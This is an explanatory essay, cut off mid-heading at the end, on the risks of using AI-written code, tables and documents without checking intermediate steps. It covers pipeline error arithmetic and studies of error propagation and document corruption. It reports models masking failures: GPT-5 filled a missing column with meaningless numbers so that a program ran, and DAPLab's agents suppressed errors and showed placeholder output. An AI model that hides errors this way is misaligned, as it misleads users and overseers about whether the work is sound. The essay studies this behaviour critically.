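# Trusting AI-generated code and documentation when the intermediate steps go unchecked

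## What does it mean to use AI-written code and documents without checking each step?

AI models now write a large share of new software, along with many of its tests, data tables and explanatory documents. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for 2026 and found that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's permanent record). Scientists also use AI models to process data and run statistics. A person who asks for such work usually receives every intermediate product, such as the script, the table and the notes, but often uses the final result without opening the rest.

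People rely every day on programs whose inner workings they have never seen, so whether an unchecked result deserves trust is partly an old question. But a single number or page now depends on more new and unread material than before, and much of it is no longer written by people.

### One pipeline, one reader

In an invented but ordinary case, a health authority wants to know how often patients fall in its region's hospitals. It has 120 annual reports as PDF files, one per hospital. An analyst gives the job to an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running tools, code or searches. The agent writes a script (a short program) that extracts the number of falls and the number of occupied bed-days from each report. A bed-day is one patient in one bed for one day. The agent then removes duplicates and unusable rows from the resulting table, divides falls by bed-days,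 and writes a data dictionary, the document that tells later users what each column means. The analyst reads only the result, 3.8 falls per 1,000 bed-days.

This is a pipeline, a chain of steps that each use an earlier step's output as input. The cleaning works on whatever data the extraction produced, and the division works on whatever data remains after cleaning.

The analyst needs a specification and an oracle to judge whether the 3.8 is right. A specification states what a program, proof or dataset should be. Here it might read "falls per 1,000 occupied bed-days, in all 120 hospitals, for one year". An oracle is whatever decides if an output is right, such as a test, a trusted older program or a known answer. Often there is no good oracle, as here, where the authority asked for the rate because it did not already know it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien,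 Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes the same difficulty in research, where scientists write code to explore data or simulate systems they cannot observe, and so do not know beforehand what a correct result looks like.

Suppose the true rate is 4.2 falls per 1,000 bed-days, but 12 of the 120 hospitals published their figures as scanned images. The script found no text in the images and left blanks, and the cleaning step removed every row with a blank. Those 12 hospitals had 960 falls over 120,000 bed-days, about twice the rate of the others. The remaining 108 had 4,080 falls over 1,080,000 bed-days, so the calculated rate is 3.8.

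The analyst could have caught this by counting the table's rows before and after the cleaning. That would be a step check, which tests one intermediate output before the next step uses it. An end-to-end check tests only the final result of a pipeline. For example, the analyst might compare the 3.8 with last year's published rate of 4.0. This comparison is unlikely to reveal the error, because the wrong answer is exactly as close to 4.0 as the right one.

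### Loud and silent errors

If the script had stopped with an error message when it reached a password-protected file, the analyst would have known about the problem within seconds. A silent error produces plausible output with no crash, warning or failed test.

AI-written code contains both mistakes that make it fail and mistakes that don't, and the first kind does less harm than many programmers assume. Language models sometimes invent a function or a whole software library, and many programmers lost confidence in the tools when they saw this happen. The software developer Simon Willison was early to point out, in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), that an invented function fails the first time anyone runs the code, and that an agent which runs its own code detects the failure and usually repairs it. Mistakes in code that runs without failing are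 the dangerous ones. Documents can't be checked by running them, so a data dictionary that gives the wrong unit for a column produces no error.

When the agent runs and repairs its code, it therefore removes loud errors much more reliably than silent ones, so the errors left in a finished script will tend to be silent. Worse, an agent that works on the code until it runs can get it to run by turning a loud error into a silent one.

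Jamie Twiss, who heads a company that builds credit-risk models, tested how several versions of ChatGPT handle code that can't be fixed, and published the results in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (*IEEE Spectrum*, January 2026). Twiss wrote a few lines of Python that loaded a table and tried to add 1 to every value in a column that didn't exist, which crashed the program. Twiss then gave each version the error message ten times and asked for corrected code with no commentary. Because the fault was in the data, a useful response would say so or help the user find the problem. GPT-4 mostly either explained that the column was probably missing or added code that would report the problem. GPT-4.1 printed the table's actual column names in nine of its ten attempts. The newer GPT-5 made the program run every time by adding 1 to each row's position in the table and filling the new column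 with the results, which looked plausible but were meaningless.

This test used one bug and ten attempts per model, with Twiss as the only judge, so it is too small to establish the general decline in the article's title. The models were also told not to add commentary, which removed the obvious place for a warning, although GPT-4 sometimes ignored that instruction. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times. The test does clearly show how a visible error can become a hidden one. The same request about the same missing column led to an error message in one case and a column of meaningless numbers in the other.

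DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and sorted the hundreds of failures it met, up to November 2025, into nine patterns. Agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the application would keep running. In a journal app, the agent had used a placeholder where the password for an outside service belonged, so the call to the service failed. The user, who had asked for a summary of the day's entry, saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of an error. In a shop, the rule was 10% off any order over $40, but the code could instead take 10% off each *item* over $40. A basket of one $20 item and two $15 items should cost $45, but the shop would charge $50 without showing an error.

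Human programmers also make silent errors, although DAPLab contrasts agents' silent errors with traditional bugs, which it describes as visible. O'Brien and colleagues note that missed coding errors have forced retractions in healthcare and public policy research. DAPLab built no human-written applications for comparison, so its catalogue shows what kinds of silent error agents make, but not how much more often they make them than people do.

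Reviewers need different checks for omissions and wrong content. The missing hospitals in the falls example are an omission: something the source contains or the task requires that is absent from the output. The same script could have produced wrong content instead, for example by using *available* bed-days (1,500,000) where the specification asked for occupied ones, which would give a rate of 3.4. A reviewer can find that error by comparing a row of the table with the report it came from. The twelve missing hospitals have no rows to compare, so the reviewer has to know that 120 reports went in to notice that any are missing. Documents can have omissions too. The data dictionary might define each column perfectly and never mention that the cleaning step removed rows with blanks.

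### Unread work by a colleague

A human analyst could have omitted the same twelve hospitals, and a busy manager might still have read only the rate. But there are reasons to think the manager had more reason to trust the result when a human produced it.

Clear names and careful comments used to be some evidence that code was correct. A colleague who wrote them had spent time on the code, and a reader could reasonably guess that some of that time had gone into getting it right. A model produces the names and comments whether or not the logic is sound. Willison warns that the look of such code can lull people into a false sense of security. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), from a publisher for engineering managers, reports that bugs in AI code are harder to spot because the code looks polished. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said that reviewing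 AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

The volume of AI-written code also makes it harder to check. Programmers normally review each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else approves before they join the shared code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey in which half the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since their teams adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. *Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The number of changes merged with no review rose by 31.3%, and disciplined teams fared no better than the rest. Osmani thinks this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.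 He notes that Faros has a commercial interest in this account. The 31.3% is also a relative increase, so it doesn't show how large the unreviewed share was to begin with.

The least visible loss is independence between the code and its checks. When one person writes a program and another writes its tests, both have to misread the task in the same way for the mistake to get through. An agent commonly writes the code, the tests and the explanation in one session, from one reading of the request. If it takes "bed-days" to mean available beds, the script will extract the wrong figure, the test will expect that figure, and the data dictionary will repeat the mistake. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the figure is right. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 90% of respondents use AI to help develop new code, 75% to generate tests and 74% to write documentation,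 although the figures do not show how often one model does all three for the same program. Having more agents check the work only partly solves the problem. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025), a philosophical comparison of human and AI coding mistakes, notes promising results from agents that correct one another's code, but also that early mistakes tend to persist through later rounds.

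A colleague who writes code can also answer questions about it a month later. In *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Mark Williamson, chief technology officer of the debugging-tool company Undo, says that an engineer who maintains code an agent produced in seconds may never acquire the detailed knowledge that earlier generations gained by writing code themselves.

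### What used to support unread code

One reply is that using a computer already requires trusting code you haven't read. Hardly anyone reads the code of their spreadsheet program, and few programmers have read the compiler that turns their source code into machine code.

People already rely on human-written software without reading its code, but they have other reasons to trust it. Millions of people run the same spreadsheet program on their own data, so a mistake that one user misses another will report, and maintainers then fix it for everyone. The developers are also known and have reputations to lose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, emphasized trust in the programmers in a 1984 award lecture that Chacón Sartori quotes: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Thompson was worried about hidden malicious code, not honest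 mistakes, but his advice is hard to apply to either when no person wrote the software.

The script in the falls example has one user, and nobody will maintain it. The model that wrote it has many users, but their experience shows how good its scripts are on average, not whether this one is sound. A compiler turns the same source into the same program for everybody, so fixing a bug that one person reports protects the next person. A model's output involves random sampling, as Chacón Sartori stresses, so the next analyst with the same 120 reports may get a different script with different faults.

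Agents sometimes write their own code even when an established library is freely available. In one of DAPLab's examples, an agent needed the edit distance between two strings, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The agent wrote the whole algorithm from scratch instead of using an established library that computes it. DAPLab objects that this makes the program harder to maintain. It also removes a reason to trust code one hasn't read, since the library has many users and the agent's new code has none.

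Some uses need little support. The engineer Alex Ewerlöf believes people cannot hand their understanding of a system over to AI, but in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) allows three cases where the code can go unread: a proof of concept, software for one's own use, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else. The first two exceptions seem right if little depends on the outcome, but neither covers a published rate of hospital falls.

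### How common unread use is

The LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, published in November 2026, was started by 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe and finished by 325. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Much of what people report as review must therefore fall well short of understanding. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

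Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that 35% of AI-generated code at these companies goes into live use before the engineering team fully understands it, and that 81% of the leaders had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. These are managers' impressions, and there is no matching figure for outages linked to human-written code. In Sonar's larger sample, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it.

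All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured, but the academic evidence is consistent with their findings. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 written accounts, collected in the summer of 2025, in which researchers described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the output. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the team counted only checks that a respondent explicitly described, and treated a phrase like "I tested it" as running the code. More troubling, the respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

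Those accounts come from a wider survey of 868 scientists who program, reported in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025). The best predictor of how productive respondents felt with AI was the number of lines of generated code they typically accepted at once.

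## How does an error in one step reach the final result?

The falls rate was wrong because the script could not read twelve hospitals' scanned reports, those hospitals had unusually many falls, and nobody noticed the missing rows. An error makes the final result wrong only if it occurs, affects that result and goes unnoticed, and each of these has a probability.

### The arithmetic of a pipeline

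Let *e* be the chance that a step goes wrong, *m* the chance that an error in that step changes the final result, and *d* the chance that a step check catches the error before the next step uses it. The step then damages the result unnoticed with probability e × m × (1 − d). If the steps are independent, and someone correctly repairs every error that a check catches, the chance of an unnoticed wrong result after n steps is:

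1 − (1 − e₁m₁(1 − d₁)) × (1 − e₂m₂(1 − d₂)) × … × (1 − eₙmₙ(1 − dₙ))

If ten steps each go wrong 5% of the time and every error reaches the result (m = 1), the chance of a wrong result without checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If a check at each step catches 80% of errors, each step lets an error through 1% of the time, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If there are no checks but only half of errors affect the result (m = 0.5), the chance is 22%. Only silent errors count toward *e*, because a script that crashes produces no result.

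The same arithmetic shows how long a pipeline can run before an error becomes likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that if each step succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance is 50% after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, about 69 steps at 99%, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. When per-step accuracy is already high, a small improvement therefore makes a large difference to a long pipeline.

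The product formula can hold despite some dependence between steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a version for pipelines in which a check accepts or rejects each result and the model tries again after a rejection. Their proof assumes a limit on how often a step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right, but it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. They also show that extra retries don't make the accepted results more accurate. In the ten-step example, if a check catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work, about 1 in 96 accepted results is still wrong, whether the model has two attempts or 200. By their condition, guaranteeing a 95% chance that a 100-step chain is correct requires a check that leaves only about 1 in 2,000 accepted results wrong.

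In real pipelines, *e* and *m* also change from step to step. Some errors disappear before they reach the result, and others make new errors more likely.

### Errors that disappear

Misspelled hospital ward names in the script would not have affected the falls rate, because the calculation never uses them. Such an error has an *m* of zero, while a wrong bed-day count has an *m* close to one. *m* can also vary within a single answer. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected computing faults into a language model while it was writing its answers. In one mathematics problem, faults at most of the points tested left accuracy near 100%, but faults at two points lowered it by up to 10%. Faults early in an answer were also harder to recover from. The study tested hardware-style faults rather than reasoning mistakes, so its percentages don't carry over to scripts and tables.

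A later step can also correct an earlier one, or spoil it. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran 673 multiple-choice questions through pipelines built from three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the outcome. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong as planner in 213 of 526 cases, but only 84 of the final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 of its mistakes. No model in either later role had a rate above 1.9% for turning right answers into wrong ones.

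Barrak concludes that most lasting failures begin with the planner, but the study's design favours this conclusion. The planner answered the whole question instead of writing a plan, and the scoring rule attributed the failure to the planner whenever all three agents were wrong, although the other two could have solved the question themselves. Errors are also easier to correct in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended tasks.

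The number of agents that receive an error seems to matter more than which agent makes it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted false information into six arrangements of cooperating agents, which answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When every agent that read the shared input received the false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents with correct information can outweigh one misled agent, but when all the agents share a mistake, none of them can correct it. A misread specification is a shared mistake of this kind, because every step in the pipeline works from it.

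The same researchers tried to predict how far an error would travel. Their method, REPA, runs each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, and scores how much every agent's input and output changes. It uses many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change. For a simple chain with a single score, REPA multiplies these estimates together. Suppose three agents in a row pass on 50%, 120% and 80% of the change they receive. The middle agent amplifies the error and the other two dampen it, so 48% of the original change reaches the end. If several routes lead to the final answer, REPA adds their contributions. The full method does this with four scores at once, including one for factual errors and one for invented content.

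REPA's ranking of the experimental conditions by their sensitivity to errors was close to the ranking from the actual runs. The average correlation was 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that related the inserted error directly to the final output and ignored the agents in between. REPA was only slightly better than the direct method at predicting the size of the change, with an average miss of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26. Another AI model scored all the changes, and the team tested that model's accuracy with a different scoring procedure from the one used for these predictions. So REPA may help an engineer find the fragile parts of a pipeline, but it can't supply a reliable *m* for the formula.

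### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less accurate after it has made mistakes. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so the test separated new mistakes from those carried over from earlier turns.

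All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

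Models that reason at length before answering were the exception. Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Agents now commonly run on such models, so the effect may be weaker today than the study's main result suggests. Prompting the other models to verify earlier answers had mixed results, but showing them only the most recent turns clearly helped.

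That remedy works much better for a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure, than for an agent that changes files. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that the earlier evidence came from invented records with no surrounding environment. An agent can lose the record of a mistake while the mistake's effects remain on the disk. If the record no longer showed that the falls agent had removed the rows with blanks, the rows would still be gone and the agent would have less reason to look for them.

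A model that usually solves a problem may still fail when the conversation already contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, success without the wrong answers barely predicted success with them (a correlation of 0.13), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

Inherited mistakes are also common in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used AI models to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed runs of software and computer-use agents. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, compared with 39% in the last third. The rest followed from earlier mistakes. When no error message appeared, agents noticed their own mistake in only about one run in seven. Setting *d* to one in seven in the ten-step example would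 lower the chance of a wrong result only from 40% to 35%. But the sample excluded successful runs, so it probably understates how often agents recover.

AI models also have more trouble locating the first error in long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy at this task fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, questions and failed runs, but DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated editing, measures how damage accumulates in working files.

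### Altered figures in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed individual errors through a pipeline of four agents that answers questions about companies. The Researcher, the only agent that sees a company's official filings, copies figures from them. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures, the Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks that the text is internally consistent.

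Immediately after the Researcher's step, the authors altered 346 figures across 140 questions. These were seeded errors, which are faults planted to measure how many a check catches. The authors moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then searched for the alterations in every agent's output in two ways. GPT-4o served as an AI reviewer, a model asked to find faults in another model's output, and looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. A simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

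| Output searched | AI reviewer | Numeric checker | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the error changing form. A reader can check a wrong cost figure directly against the filing. Once the Analyst has turned that figure into a growth rate, the reader must work backwards to find the error. The Writer may then blame the growth on supply problems, which gives the reader a reason to believe the incorrect rate.

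This explanation is plausible, but some of the decline may have occurred because some altered figures never reached the final report, so nobody could find them there. In a later experiment with no checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. A missing figure may be harmless unless a ratio calculated from it remains.

The paper's main claim comes from that later experiment, which ran all the agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the unchecked pipeline with two others. In one, the finished report was given an end-to-end check, and 58.4% of the altered figures survived. In the other, the same numeric check ran after each of the first three agents and passed corrections to the next one, and 16.2% survived. The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

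The comparison can't support so strong a conclusion, because the end-to-end check ran after the last agent had finished and no agent acted on what it found. The check could therefore hardly reduce the share of altered figures in the report, and the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked pipeline is probably chance variation between runs. A fairer test would have sent the report back for correction.

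The numeric checker's results suggest how such a test might have turned out. It found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text in the first experiment, while the step checks caught 76.9% in the later one. This gap of about ten points is much smaller than the 42-point gap between the survival rates, though it is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different models and slightly different matching rules. Step checks would have another advantage because correcting a figure at the end also means redoing every ratio and sentence based on it.

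The results also show that multiplying the miss rates of checks that are not independent can underestimate how many errors escape. The three step checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that each one missed (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) and predict that 10.6% should get through. In fact, 23.1% escaped all three checks, more than twice the prediction. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the 16.2% that survived, but survival is a different quantity, because some figures drop out of the text without any check flagging them.

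The second and third checks together added only 1.5 percentage points to the first. All three compared numbers with the same reference values by the same method, so they tended to miss the same errors, such as figures whose units or rounding had changed. Because the checks were not independent, multiplication is wrong here, and the formula should count running one kind of check three times as little better than running it once.

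The third check's 10.7% also needs care, because it is a share of all 346 alterations, and only 24.6% of them were still present in the Writer's draft in this version of the pipeline. The check therefore flagged a little under half of those that remained. The paper interprets the 10.7% as evidence that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative, but that 90% includes alterations that were no longer in the draft.

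Step checks also left gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an altered figure, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. Scores for the reports' internal consistency fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, although true figures don't raise that score. Even so, 96 of the 140 reports contained no altered figure, compared with 28 with the end-to-end check.

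The percentages are a poor guide to current pipelines because GPT-4o mini, which ran the agents in the first experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both small, older models. The strongest AI reviewer in the study, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the altered figures in the Researcher's output, while GPT-4o found 72.0%. All the errors were sizeable changes to numbers, introduced at the first step. The lesson more likely to last is that a figure is easiest to check while it can still be compared directly with its source, which is one consideration in choosing which steps to review.

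### More steps or fewer

The number of steps in a pipeline depends partly on how one divides the work. A single script that merges, cleans and analyses data can go wrong in as many places as three separate scripts. So although the formula seems to favour short pipelines, because every extra step adds a chance of error, combining steps doesn't necessarily make a pipeline more reliable.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to merge 12 annual files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each organisation, fit a regression and draw a chart. In half of the 480 runs, the model wrote one script for the whole job. In the other half, it wrote a separate script for each of the five steps, and each script needed the previous one's output.

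Splitting the work across several scripts caused more loud failures, because one crash stopped everything after it. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run with a single script. With five, it finished none, because its second script always mishandled a file path. The study didn't let models rerun and repair their code, and an agent that could would probably have fixed the path error quickly.

Silent differences in the data preparation affected the estimates under both arrangements. Some runs left out whole files, and others differed in how they ordered tied records or treated missing organisation names. The output almost always had the right columns and data types, so it would have passed a format check, but the slope of the regression varied in size and sign. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, which suggests that a few early choices determined most of the variation. Most runs still showed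 no statistically significant relationship, though a small number of single-script runs could have led an analyst to report one. Cui and Alexander don't call these differences errors, because their instructions left the choices open, as a manager's instructions often do.

Giving some of the AI's steps to ordinary code may be a safer way to shorten a pipeline. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this on 20 tasks that involved turning a plain-English question about a program into a query for Joern, a code-analysis tool. In one version, an agent chose and ran a series of tools. In another, the model only filled in a fixed form, and a conventional program with its own tests turned the form into a query. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the form version produced the right result in 58.3% of trials and the agent version in 25.0%.

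Narasimhan suggests that compounding is part of the explanation, since four tool calls that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the agent, which had to match the tool's raw output with an answer in prose. The models were also small and old by current standards. Still, the principle fits the formula, because once someone has tested a fixed program, its *e* is close to zero every time the pipeline uses it.

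### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors do not always compound as in the ten-step example, and that very long tasks can succeed. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers.

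The system gave each move to a fresh agent, which received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For every move, it collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It also threw away any reply that was too long or had the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong in early trials.

Voting greatly reduces mistakes when errors are independent. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. The chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))³). If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes. Voting cuts the chance of a mistake on each move to about one in a billion, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being correct. The same rule would cut the chance of a wrong result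 in the ten-step example from 40% to 0.15%.

The number of votes needed per step also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The agents were given a correct strategy, so none had to work out what to do overall. The position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs, so no agent has to read a long record of earlier work. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count votes by checking which answers match exactly. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct answer to every step.

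Most importantly, the errors were close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. There were exceptions to this independence, including one move that needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspect replies helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which several answers were wrong together.

Majority voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, where it brought only marginal gains. This may be because the models had the record of earlier turns in their context when they voted, so a mistake in that record could skew all the votes at once.

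Voting would suit the falls pipeline even less. Its instructions didn't cover blank rows, and two correct cleaning scripts would rarely match character for character. A program could compare the resulting tables instead, but removing incomplete rows is a common way to clean data, so most of the agents might do it. The winning table would then be missing the same twelve hospitals. Meyerson and colleagues recognise this weakness in their method, and warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

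## How much is lost when a model edits the same files many times?

Each agent in the Towers of Hanoi experiment made one small move in a fixed format. In office work, a model often receives a whole file, changes part of it and returns a new version. The next request starts from that version. If the model also drops a paragraph or changes a figure by mistake, the error stays in the file, and the user may never notice it without comparing versions.

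Microsoft Research built DELEGATE-52 to measure how this damage accumulates. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports that even the three strongest models tested lost about 25% on average over 20 edits.

### The round-trip test

One of the test files is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model is asked to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, it is asked to merge those files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, each starting from the previous one's output.

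To grade the split on its own, someone would have to prepare a correct set of category files, and do the same for each of the benchmark's 2,125 editing tasks. The round trip needs no answer key because its result can be compared with the original file.

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and scores how well two versions match. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Every edit took place in a fresh session, so a record of past mistakes couldn't mislead the models as it did in the running-total experiment. Damage could carry over only through the files.

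A perfect score doesn't prove that both edits were right. If the model puts a train ticket in the meals file, the merge still returns it to its place by date and the score is 100%, but anyone who used the meals file in between would have the wrong total. Partly completed edits are also easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. GPT-5.4 classified about 12,400 of the edits and judged that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them. A low score doesn't show which of the two edits did the damage. The test also works only for edits with an exact inverse, which excludes summarising, cutting and most changes of style.

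### Results for 19 models

The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), several possible edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need. The table gives the scores of six of the 19 models. Its last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

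| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Score after 10 | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. These percentages are based on how closely the content matches the original, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared.

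Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the Python files. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on prose. A programmer who has seen a model edit Python reliably therefore has little reason to trust it as much with documentation.

Longer files lost a larger share of their content. In a smaller test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in files of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in files ten times as long. Removing unneeded files raised its final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

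### Does the damage compound?

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points of the content in the first round trip but only 0.6 in the tenth, and it kept 71.5% after all ten. If every round trip had removed the same share of the remaining content as the first, only 56% (0.943¹⁰) would have been left. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 58.7% after 50 round trips, compared with the roughly 5% that would have been left at that constant rate.

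One reason is that the researchers repeated edits, because most environments had fewer than ten. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% when it performed and reversed the same edit ten times, and 67% when the edits varied. Files seem to reach a form that repeating the same edit doesn't damage much further, while each new kind of edit brings new ways to fail. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits per file would have caused larger losses, and that is closer to what happens when a person asks for something new each time.

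The other reason is that an average combines files the model handles well with files it handles badly. Suppose half the files lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, as it was for GPT-5.4. After ten, it is 65% rather than the 56% that compounding the average would give, because half the files are still intact. Applying one average error rate to a mixed set of files therefore overstates how fast they will decay.

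The paper's description of long files as a "snowballing" problem also needs qualifying. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The loss grew about fivefold over ten times as many round trips, which is slower than if each round trip had added the same loss.

A short trial is a poor predictor of how well a model will do over many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but finished 16 points apart.

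### Few errors, but large ones

Most of the damage to individual files came suddenly, although the averages look like slow, steady decay. A model might return a file almost unchanged for several round trips and then lose ten points or more in one. Such drops accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and for at least as large a share of every other model's.

GPT-5.4 had at least one large drop in 55% of its runs. The published averages imply that those runs lost roughly 48 points each to large drops, while smaller errors lowered scores by an average of about six points across all runs. Its average score of 71.5% therefore combines many nearly intact files with many severely damaged ones.

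The errors were sparse in that few round trips caused them, but they could affect many lines. A ten-point drop might come from one missing section or from dozens of wrong amounts in a single rewrite.

This pattern means that someone who checks only the first few edits and finds them sound can miss a large drop later. In 70% of GPT-5.4's runs, the first three round trips contained no large drop, but more than a third of those runs had one later. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a quarter of the runs without an early large drop had one later.

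Spreading the inspections out helps only a little. If the damage happens in one of ten round trips, a person who checks three of them at random will miss it 70% of the time. Because the drops are large, a rough comparison after every edit would probably catch more of them than a careful reading of a few edits.

### Deleted or altered

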